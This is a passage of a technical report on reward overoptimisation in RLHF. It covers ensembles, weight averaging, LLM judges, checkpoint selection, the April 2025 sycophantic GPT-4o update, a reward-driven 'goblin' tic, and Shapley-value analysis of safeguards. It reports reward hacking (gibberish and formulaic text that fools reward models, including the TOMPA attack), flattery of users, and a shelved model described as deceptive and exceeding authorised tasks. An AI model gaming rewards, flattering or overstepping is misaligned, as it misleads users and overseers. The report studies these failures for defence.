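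The evidence so far suggests that ensemble members usually don't share errors on gibberish, even though it is also far from the training data. The three reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked had different weaknesses, and an ensemble of their target and second models would have marked down text on which the two disagreed. Ensembles should therefore work better against gibberish than against padding or lists. However, these models came from different base models, and reward models that differ only in their random seeds vary less.

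### One reward model in place of several

Scoring each reply with five reward models takes five times as much memory and computing as using one. Ramé and colleagues avoid this by averaging the models' weights, the numbers inside the networks, instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the data order and the starting checkpoint. Then they average the weights into a single network, which takes no more memory or computing to run than any one of the models.

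Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless model, but copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough that the averaged model at least matches their mean accuracy. The method can't be used on the pretrain ensembles that did best for Eisenstein and colleagues, because the members of those ensembles were pretrained separately.

Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging models' weights filters out individual quirks more thoroughly than averaging their scores. In their simplified two-layer model, if each training run has probability p of learning to rely on some feature of the text, averaging the scores of many runs gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². A quirk that one run in ten picks up therefore keeps 10% of its influence when scores are averaged and 1% when weights are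 averaged. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods, so averaging weights can't remove shared errors either.

The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries with a small KL penalty. Policies trained against a single reward model, or against the mean score of two, reached a peak and then collapsed. Averaging the weights of six models delayed the collapse and raised the peak, and the resulting policy won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further without raising the peak. The researchers didn't run score ensembles of more than two models because of the computation required, so the fair comparison uses two models for each method, and averaging weights did better there too.

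Ensemble members can also share a network to save computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adds three scoring layers to one 1.3-billion-parameter network and reports that this reduced the fall in gold reward over 15 passes of PPO. The three layers use the same internal representation, so they probably differ even less than separately fine-tuned models do.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build variety into one network by copying certain layers of a fine-tuned model into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and the others learn from the tokens that a router sends them. After training, they merge the eight back into an ordinary reward model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model and λ at 0.01, the merged model generally gave higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models and than weight averaging over three. Gold reward still fell after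 its peak, but by much less than with a reward model trained the usual way.

All the reward models in that study were weak. In a separate test on human comparisons of chatbot replies and answers to questions, the best merged model built on that base picked the preferred reply 58% to 61% of the time. An ordinary reward model built on a different base was right only 44.6% of the time on one set, worse than guessing. Merging might help less with stronger reward models.

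### Evaluators from different developers

Ensembles of models from different companies should share fewer errors than five copies of one model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried such a mixed ensemble, using LLM judges in place of trained reward models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without access to the correct answers. A judge read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

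When the policy acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer excessively.

Averaging the rewards from four judges, including added models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, made the reward smoother, but the collapse still came late in training. The policy had found phrasing that most of the judges accepted.

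This result is stronger than it looks, because averaging logarithms lets one judge's low score sharply reduce the reward. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 0.1%, the average is −1.73, the same as if all four had given it about 18%. A reward that kept climbing under this rule probably needed broad agreement among the judges. The paper's training objective also has no KL term, so the ensemble may have worked without the small penalty that Coste's team found it needed.

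Showing the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts provided the answers to 1% of the prompts, accuracy declined only slightly in long runs. Extra judges could not supply those answers if they all made the same mistake.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) address the shared-error problem directly in *From Curiosity to Caution* by measuring how unfamiliar a reply is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary replies. The network predicts these activations accurately for text like its training data and poorly for unusual text, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. This method needs only one reward model.

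They tested it with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On school mathematics, choosing by reward alone reached at most 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 replies to choose from. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 replies was 81.1%. On harder reasoning problems, unlike those the small network had learned from, choosing among 512 replies scored 1.7% by reward alone and 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar reply scored 22.1%.

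Like the KL penalty, the method penalizes unusual text. But it measures how unfamiliar a reply is to the reward model's internals, while the KL penalty uses the reply's probability under the reference policy, so the two might treat token loops differently. The experiment used best-of-n sampling, which only selects among replies from an unchanged policy, so it can't show whether the method would keep a policy's output readable through a long run of reinforcement learning.

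### Could ensembles explain the clean text of released models?

Readable text doesn't require an ensemble. Hollinsworth and colleagues got mostly fluent output with one reward model per run, and Miao and colleagues describe the standard RLHF pipeline as having a single learned reward model.

At least one released model was trained with a single reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training language models, uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B for its RLHF stage, an open reward model and one of the two that TOMPA fooled. The recipe adds a penalty for long replies and tracks the score on held-out prompts every five steps, and the released version comes from iteration 29. Stopping early and starting from a fluent model may have kept the run away from the reward model's worst errors.

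Developers may use several reward models for different purposes, which can be mistaken for an ensemble. One might score helpfulness and another safety. If the helpfulness model overrates a string of nonsense, the safety model doesn't check whether the string was helpful. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model for both correctness and brevity, a combination unrelated to catching errors. The length penalty in *Rufus-Air* also serves a separate goal.

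The ensemble experiments here were all research runs with small models, and they don't establish what companies do when they train products. Several researchers on two of the studies worked at Google DeepMind, so a leading developer has at least investigated ensembles, but this doesn't show whether its released models depend on them.

Cost may also deter developers. The ensembles that worked best need a separately pretrained language model for each reward model, and pretraining five would be very expensive at the scale of a leading lab. A developer could use the same computing power for one larger reward model instead. In the dialogue experiment, a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models led to a score of 2.29 at λ = 0.025, against 2.32 for a single 3-billion-parameter model. On Reddit summaries at λ = 0.01, the ensemble did better, at 2.04 against 1.73. Coste and colleagues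 found that ensembles still helped with larger reward models, so a developer with enough computing power could build an ensemble of larger models.

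## Choosing checkpoints by human evaluation

An ensemble changes the reward during training. Developers can also discard bad models after training. They train many versions of a model, reject most of them on automatic scores, ask people to compare the rest, and release one. Users never see the rejected versions, even if some of them write gibberish.

### From many runs to one release

In each round of RLHF for the Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained several variants and used its newest reward models to pick the best, which *Llama 2* (2023) presents as a way to save money and time. People judged only the major versions. Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, and Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

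Saved checkpoints can be quite far apart and still be useful. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward, a policy that has moved x times the distance at which reward peaks gets x(1 − ln x) of the peak reward. If the peak falls near 1,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 200, one checkpoint will be within 100 steps of the peak and get more than 99% of the peak reward, provided distance grows in proportion to the number of steps.

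The developer still needs a reliable score to find that checkpoint. Proxy reward keeps rising after gold reward has peaked, so anyone who selected by proxy reward would always keep the last checkpoint. Meta had three annotators rate each answer on a seven-point scale and found that its reward models' scores broadly agreed with the ratings. It also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public comparison data. Meta saw no sign of its own scores drifting away from human preferences, and suspected that regular retraining was helping to prevent this.

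Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT varied with the judge. Meta's reward models favoured Llama 2 from the third round onwards. GPT-4 favoured it by a smaller margin, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties. The lead shrank as the judge became more independent of the reward Meta had trained on, but the prompts also differed, so the judge may not explain all of the shrinkage.

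Google used a separate language model as an automatic judge for Gemma, a family of small open models. For each held-out prompt, the judge chose the better of two replies, one from the candidate model and one from a baseline model. Google used the results to set the hyperparameters for RLHF and, according to *Gemma* (2024), to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward. People compared the final release candidates with a rival model, Mistral 7B, on about 1,000 general prompts and 400 safety prompts.

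Automatic judges can miss faults that any reader would notice. For instance, Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave high scores to the policy that refused almost every request.

Developers also have to train policies to find out which reward model to use. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) compares the Alibaba team's reward model with several others on four benchmarks, and concludes that such benchmarks don't accurately predict how well a policy trained against a given reward model will perform. Coste and colleagues similarly found that a proxy reward model's held-out error didn't reveal whether a policy would overoptimise it. A developer therefore has good reason to train several policies and compare their outputs.

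OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of how a company reviews a product before release. In the year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, the company tested many small changes separately and combined them into a single model. It then put the combined model through four kinds of check:

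- Offline evaluations measure the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Expert testers spend time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations look mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and also cover sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.
- In small A/B tests, some users get the new model, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

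More recently, OpenAI has moved part of the process earlier. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. The evaluation is aimed at harmful conduct, but it gives the company another chance to discard a version before public release.

### Released models are a selected sample

Clean public output understates how often training goes wrong. Suppose a developer trains five models, each run has a 50% chance of ending in gibberish, and raters always recognise the broken ones. All five runs fail only about 3% of the time, so the developer has a readable model to release in the other 97%. If each run had only a 10% chance of failing, the developer would have a readable model 99.999% of the time. These probabilities are so close that outsiders can infer very little about the failure rate from a clean release.

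The calculation assumes that runs fail independently, but they often share a reward model, a starting policy and most of their settings, so a flaw that breaks one run may break all of them. The developer then has to discard the runs and change the recipe that produced the gibberish, perhaps by raising λ or retraining the reward model.

Selection also can't supply a readable model if training almost never produces one. If 99% of runs failed, a set of five would include a readable model only about 5% of the time. Selection can therefore hide occasional collapses, but something else must keep a reasonable share of the runs readable.

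Outsiders usually hear about a rejected version only if the developer chooses to describe it. If Ziegler and colleagues had not reported the policy that wrote only sexually explicit text, nobody using their other models would have known it existed. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to exceed its authorised tasks. Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's stated reasons for holding back the earlier version concerned its conduct, not its readability.

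### How many replies do people need to read?

If a fraction p of a model's replies are broken, the chance that a sample of n replies contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance,

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. The table applies this to several rates. The last two columns use sample sizes close to those of the final human evaluations for Gemma, with about 1,400 prompts, and Llama 2, with about 4,000.

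| Share of replies that are broken | Replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 1,400 | Chance of seeing one in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 3 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 75% | 98% |
| 1 in 9,200 | About 27,600 | 14% | 35% |
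| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 1.4% | 3.9% |

A policy that has collapsed into gibberish therefore has almost no chance of passing human evaluation. Three samples would have been enough to catch the gibberish that Ziegler's policy wrote without the KL penalty. But junk as rare as Lyu and colleagues measured before training, about one reply in 9,200, would probably not appear in a test as large as Meta's.

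Real evaluations are less sensitive than the table suggests, because the prompts may not resemble what users ask. Meta's set contained no coding or reasoning prompts, and in multi-turn conversations its raters judged only the last reply. A model that fell into loops only when writing code would have passed, however many replies people read. Raters also can't catch problems in text they never see, which is one reason a model can have unreadable reasoning traces but clean answers.

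Even when raters see a broken reply, the developer may not act on it, because raters in a side-by-side comparison record a preference and the developer looks at the win rate. On the general prompts, Gemma 1.1's 7-billion-parameter model won 61.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 59.3% to 63%). If 1% of its replies turned into gibberish and lost every comparison, the win rate would fall by about 0.6 points, well inside that interval. About 3% of replies would have to be gibberish to lower the win rate to about the bottom of the interval. To catch rarer faults, the developer has to read the losing replies or ask raters to flag broken text separately.

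Human raters are, however, more reliable at spotting gibberish than their general record suggests. Meta had three people judge each comparison, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect. That is fairly low, but agreement was higher when one model was clearly better than the other. Most of the disagreement was presumably about which of two decent answers was more helpful. Three people are unlikely to disagree about a page of random tokens, and if one of them misses it, the other two will probably notice.

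A/B tests can cover far more text than any team of raters. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If the company had shown one in a thousand of those users a single reply each from a candidate model, a fault affecting one reply in 9,200 would have appeared about 54 times. But the company judges these tests by totals, such as the share of replies that users rate with a thumbs-down, and 54 bad replies in half a million would barely change them. A program that searches the text for loops and rare tokens would be better at finding such faults, as long as someone has specified what to look for.

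Some rare faults do reach the public. The looping bug that affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic was rare enough that it could pass a test of 1,000 prompts without changing the overall result, though training may not have caused it.

Fluent exploits can pass human evaluation at much higher frequencies than degenerate text, because a reader has to notice them and also dislike them. The first Gemma models seem to have opened replies with "Sure," far too often. According to the version 1.1 release notes in Google's *Gemma Model Card*, the update stopped the models from always starting this way. Google released the first version even though anyone who tested it would have seen the habit within a few replies.

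### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

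Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse what training favours. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward and user ratings for 10%, flattery loses 1.5 points. If each counts for half, the same scores give flattery a 0.5-point advantage, and training starts to encourage it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its own.

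The offline evaluations generally looked fine, including those that tested behaviour, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. But some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

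Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites employees who said otherwise about the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They said the team found that the candidate, known internally as HH, was too inclined to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Users in the tests had preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it every day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the investigation, reports that management approved the release to prioritise engagement.

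The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the results it compared in the tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on both the reward and the tests. Meta ran the same risk when it selected Llama 2 variants with the reward models it had used to train them. It brought in GPT-4 and human raters partly for that reason.

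After the wider release, OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday knew something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to evaluate updates for sycophancy before release and to test some of them early with volunteers.

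By this report's definitions, the sycophantic replies were plausible-looking exploits. They were fluent, and many users preferred them. Human evaluation helped the exploit get through, because OpenAI launched the model based on users' approval. If the replies had been gibberish, the same users would have given them a thumbs-down and stopped coming back, and the expert testers would have reported much more than a vague feeling.

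### The goblin habit

The checks missed flattery because users liked it, and they missed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins because each mention looked harmless. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for both to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

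A team comparing pairs of replies would probably have missed the increase in goblin mentions. A single "little goblin" in a metaphor is no reason to reject an answer, and the only fault was how often the word appeared. Suppose one reply in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch and 2.75 in 10,000 did afterwards. In 4,000 replies, raters would expect to see 0.4 goblins from the old model and 1.1 from the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The increase becomes obvious only in a much larger sample, and only if someone thinks to count the word.

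OpenAI didn't find the rate especially alarming at first. After GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a larger increase, and a second analysis pointed to the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

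To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Presumably creature metaphors often came with the playfulness that OpenAI wanted, so the signal rewarded them as a sign of playfulness.

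The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The same network produces both kinds of reply, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely in one style can make it more likely in others.

The habit then spread in a second way, through fine-tuning data. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the rewarded outputs mentioned creatures more often than usual. A model fine-tuned on them uses those words more, and some of its outputs may end up in the next set of examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant.

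This kind of feedback also weakens the KL penalty when the fine-tuned model is the reference policy. If fine-tuning makes a word ten times as likely, the penalty for using it falls by λ ln 10, or about 2.3λ. Gibberish could in principle spread the same way, but developers would have to leave it in the examples, and it is much easier to notice than a mention of a goblin.

The goblins fit the definition of a plausible-looking exploit. Users preferred the flattering model in tests, but nobody seems to have asked for more goblins, and the habit earned reward only because the signal for playfulness was faulty. The replies were readable and usually still answered the question. A model that put a goblin in every sentence would be producing degenerate text, much as Stiennon's overoptimised summariser did when it used the same misspelt phrases in almost every summary. OpenAI's models never got that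 far, and people noticed the habit while it was still much milder.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly calls for it. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

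## Dividing the credit between overlapping safeguards

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Llama 2's chat models, for example, had a fluent starting point, short PPO runs, a reward model that Meta kept retraining, and human raters at the end. One way to test whether a safeguard matters is to remove it, train again and see whether the text gets worse. Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they did this with the KL penalty, but the method is misleading when safeguards overlap.

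### When removing a safeguard changes nothing

Suppose a KL penalty and a short run are each enough to keep a model's text readable. If a researcher removes the penalty, the run still ends before the policy has moved far. If the researcher restores the penalty and extends the run, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves. The text stays readable in both experiments, so each safeguard looks unnecessary, but a developer who therefore drops both gets degenerate text.

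Real experiments come close to this. On Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task, a policy trained with a pretrain ensemble and a λ of 0.1 scored 1.51. Weakening the penalty to 0.025 lowered the score by 0.29, and replacing the ensemble with a single reward model lowered it by 0.08. Doing both lowered it by 1.86, about five times the sum of the two separate drops.

Biologists face the same problem when they delete genes or destroy neurons to learn what each one does. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues explain in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) that removing one element often has little visible effect, because a duplicate gene or another pathway can do the same job. They recommend removing several elements at once.

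Two safeguards can hide each other's effects even when neither is perfect. Suppose half of all runs collapse with no safeguard, and each safeguard independently prevents 90% of collapses. With one safeguard, 5% of runs collapse, and with both, 0.5% do. Removing one makes collapse ten times as common, but a researcher who trains eight policies with only one safeguard has about a one-in-three chance of seeing any collapse. Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for most of their configurations and describe three as the usual number.

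### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

Philosophers have long argued about a similar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. A problem for this idea is a case in which one assassin shoots a dictator and a second, who was ready to fire, holds back on seeing the first pull the trigger. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin, but she still killed him. Lewis responded by tracing the chain of events, which links the first assassin to the death through her bullet but does not link the second.

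If a policy never samples gibberish during training, the KL penalty on gibberish is an unused backup. Researchers could check whether this happened by counting the broken replies in a training run and recording the penalty each one received. This wouldn't settle everything, because the penalty might also have stopped an earlier drift that would have led to gibberish.

Three terms help to separate the possibilities:

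- A safeguard is necessary if the text breaks whenever it is missing, whatever else is in place.
- A safeguard is sufficient if it keeps the text readable on its own.
- A safeguard contributes if adding it to some combination of the others makes readable text more likely.

In the example of the penalty and the short run, either safeguard is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. If removing a safeguard from a full recipe does no harm, the safeguard isn't necessary there, but it may still have an effect. Adding it to a bare recipe tests whether it is sufficient. Both results apply only to the set-up tested. Ziegler's 24-token task needed the KL penalty or something like it, while long runs with an answer checker have stayed mostly readable without a KL penalty.

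A safeguard can also be necessary without being sufficient. Kaufman and colleagues studied five yeast genes that help to repair DNA damaged by ultraviolet light. In their simplified formula, the cell repairs nothing without the gene RAD18, and RAD18 alone repairs nothing. Deleting another gene, REV3, cuts the predicted performance to 39% of normal. In RLHF, the fluent starting model might play a role like RAD18's, because a KL penalty can only pull a policy towards the kind of text the reference policy produces.

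### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result. Start with no safeguards, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much each one improves the result when it arrives. Then repeat this for every possible order and average each safeguard's gains. For safeguard i among n safeguards, the value is

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [ v(S + i) − v(S) ].

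The sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of safeguards that come before i in the order, and v(S) is the result when those safeguards are in place.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* compares dividing credit to colleagues sharing an office energy bill. Equal shares would be unfair if some people use more energy, and a person who uses none should pay nothing. Likewise, a safeguard that never changes the result gets a Shapley value of zero, and two interchangeable safeguards get equal values. The values add up to the total improvement from having all the safeguards.

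Suppose readable text scores 1, unreadable text scores 0, and either of two safeguards is enough to keep the text readable. The safeguard added first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of ½. *ModelLens* (2026), a paper on choosing AI models for particular tasks, found a similar overlap between a model's name and its description. Each helped considerably on its own but added less when the other was already present. Shapley values captured this overlap, which leaving out one feature at a time obscured.

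Two safeguards that are both necessary also get ½ each, because whichever is added second always gets all the credit. But a developer could safely drop one safeguard in the first case and neither in the second, so the average can't replace the individual results.

With two safeguards, the Shapley value is the average of an addition test on a bare recipe and a removal test on the full one. Six safeguards can be added in 720 orders and form 64 combinations. Kaufman and colleagues partly solved a similar problem with yeast genes. They had results for 21 of the 32 combinations and trained a predictor to estimate the rest. Shapley values can also be negative. In the same researchers' analysis of a worm's sense of smell and taste, the worms were better on average at reaching attractive chemicals without one particular pair of neurons.

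### A worked example

Take the illustrative gold-reward curve used earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. One safeguard is a short run that stops at d = 2.72, or about 7.4 nats of KL divergence. A KL penalty that stops the policy at the same point would give the same gold reward on this curve. Without either, a long run reaches d = 12, or 144 nats. The other safeguard is four rounds of reward-model training instead of one. The formula for several rounds gives these gold rewards:

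| Reward-model training | Long run (d = 12) | Short run (d = 2.72) |
|---|---|---|
| One round | −2.91 | 1.36 |
| Four rounds | 5.41 | 3.24 |

Either safeguard alone keeps the score above zero, the average for the starting policy. The short run raises the score by 4.27, from −2.91 to 1.36, if it is added first, but lowers it by 2.16 if it is added after the four rounds. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 1.05. The four rounds raise the score by 8.32 if they come first and by 1.89 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 5.10. The two values sum to 6.15, the difference in score between having both safeguards and having neither.

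The short run has a positive value even though a developer who already retrains the reward model would do better without it. Four rounds of retraining keep the reward model accurate over a greater distance, so stopping at 2.72 gives up most of the available improvement.

The values also depend on details unrelated to how well the safeguards work. The table shows the effect of changing one detail at a time.

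| Set-up | Short run's value | Four rounds' value |
|---|---|---|
| Long run reaches d = 12 | 1.05 | 5.10 |
| Long run reaches only d = 6 | −0.40 | 3.02 |
| Long run reaches d = 30 | 12.92 | 11.34 |
| Long run reaches d = 12, and "short" means stopping each round at d = 2.72 | 2.15 | 6.20 |

Splitting a safeguard in two also changes the result. Suppose the developer uses both a short run and a KL penalty, and each would stop the policy at d = 2.72. If they are counted separately, each gets 1.06 and the four rounds get 4.03. Together, the two limits on distance get about twice as much credit as a single limit did before, although the second adds nothing to the first. A list of six explanations that includes both the KL penalty and short runs has the same problem.

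### Gold reward does not measure gibberish

Mean gold reward can't show how often a policy writes gibberish. A policy whose replies all score 1.36 has the same mean as one that writes 90% good replies scoring 2 and 10% gibberish scoring −4.4.

The choice of measure can also change how the credit is divided. If the researcher records only whether the score stays above zero, then in the first set-up either safeguard is enough on its own, and each gets ½. For degenerate text, the right measure would be the share of replies that readers find broken under each combination of safeguards.

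### Which tests exist

A removal test takes one safeguard out of a recipe that has others, while an addition test adds one to a recipe that has few others. A joint test varies two safeguards, ideally in all four combinations of with and without each.

The fluent starting point is the hardest safeguard to test alone. The closest test is TOMPA, an attack that turns a policy's ordinary writing into a jumble before the reward model scores it. But Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) state in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, another account of the attack, that they switched off the KL penalty. The experiment therefore removed two safeguards together and can't show how much either would have done alone.

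In the attack, the reward model scored the jumble as decoded text in its usual format, so text input can trigger the errors. In a second version, the policy and the reward model had the same vocabulary, and the researchers randomly shuffled all the token numbers except those of the special tokens. The trained policy averaged +43.78 on the Llama reward model, and all 800 replies beat GPT-5's answers.

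The table covers published tests of quality as well as readability. Sizes are for policies unless stated, in parameters.

| Explanation | Removal | Addition | Joint test | Scale | Known use by laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent starting point | Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning but kept pretraining | None known | Zhang and colleagues removed natural-language input and the KL penalty together | 7 to 8 billion | Yes, it is the standard starting point |
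| KL penalty | Ziegler and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues; Ackermann and colleagues | With run length, Gao and colleagues; with ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues | GPT-2 to 7 billion | Mixed; Anthropic used a very weak one, and some reasoning-model teams dropped it |
| Short runs | Coste and colleagues extended runs that had an ensemble and a KL penalty | Gao and colleagues tracked runs with no KL penalty | With the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues | 1.2 to 6 billion | Yes, Meta for Llama 2 |
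| Retraining on fresh samples | None known | Wolf and colleagues; Anthropic, using human raters | With combined reward models, Wolf and colleagues | 410 million in the four-round test | Yes, Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 |
| Ensembles | None known for a released model | Coste and colleagues; *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* | With the KL penalty, Eisenstein and colleagues; Coste and colleagues | About 1.3 billion, with reward models of 44 million to 3 billion | No confirmed use |
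| Checkpoint selection | None known | None known | None known | None | Yes, Meta, Google and OpenAI |

Few of these tests measured readability. Ziegler's team printed the gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues decoded theirs, but most of the others report gold reward or win rates. The column for laboratory use also doesn't show whether the laboratory's model needed the safeguard.

Coste and colleagues concluded from longer runs of 10,000 steps that reward model ensembles remove the need for early stopping. But those runs also used a KL penalty, so they can't show that an ensemble alone would be enough.

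No controlled experiment has tested how much checkpoint selection reduces degenerate text, though one would be easy to design. Researchers could train many policies, pick one at random, have people choose another, and count the broken replies from each. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 isn't such a test, because its fault was flattery rather than broken text and there was no randomly chosen model to compare it with.

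### Several changes at once

Laboratories usually change several things at once in the models they release. The sycophantic GPT-4o update combined multiple changes that had each looked beneficial to OpenAI individually. Testing each change separately measures only its effect when added first, which is one position in the Shapley calculation, and misses how the changes interact.

Research experiments can have the same fault. In Wolf and colleagues' four rounds, pooling also brought extra data. Similarly, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* compared a full ensemble, whose members each trained for three passes through the data, with a shared network trained for one pass.

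The estimate of a component's effect also depends on how researchers remove it. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), a study of networks that label sequences, found that removing a component from a trained network and retraining without it could give estimates about ten times apart. Removing it from the trained network also disabled a path that other parts of the network shared, so the measured effect included the loss of both.

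If an RLHF experiment replaces the fluent starting model, the KL penalty could also stop favoring fluent text, because the reference policy is usually a copy of that model. Researchers could separate the two effects by starting from a damaged policy while keeping a fluent reference policy. They would also need to retune λ and the learning rate for each combination, because settings chosen for the full recipe may understate how well each reduced recipe can perform.

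### Simulated raters

Most controlled tests replace human annotators with a model, and the choice of model can make overoptimisation disappear. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared 7-billion-parameter models trained on preferences from three sources: human crowdworkers, 13 simulated annotators with random errors added, and a single GPT-4 prompt.

Win rates rose and then fell as training continued with labels from humans or the simulated panel, but they didn't fall with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 did best on the usual test of a simulated rater, agreeing with the majority of three human raters 68% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. But its labels varied less than people's, with a variance of 0.1 against 0.35, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent labels are partly what makes human-trained reward models easy to overoptimise. A researcher testing safeguards with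 GPT-4's labels might have concluded that long training runs didn't need them.

Simulated raters differ from people even with added noise. The best PPO policy trained on the simulated panel's labels won 43% of comparisons judged by people, about the same as the fine-tuned model before PPO (44%). A policy trained on human labels won 55%. Random noise also favors ensembles over other safeguards. Coste and colleagues found that their ensembles still helped when they flipped 35% of the labels, but real raters also make systematic errors.

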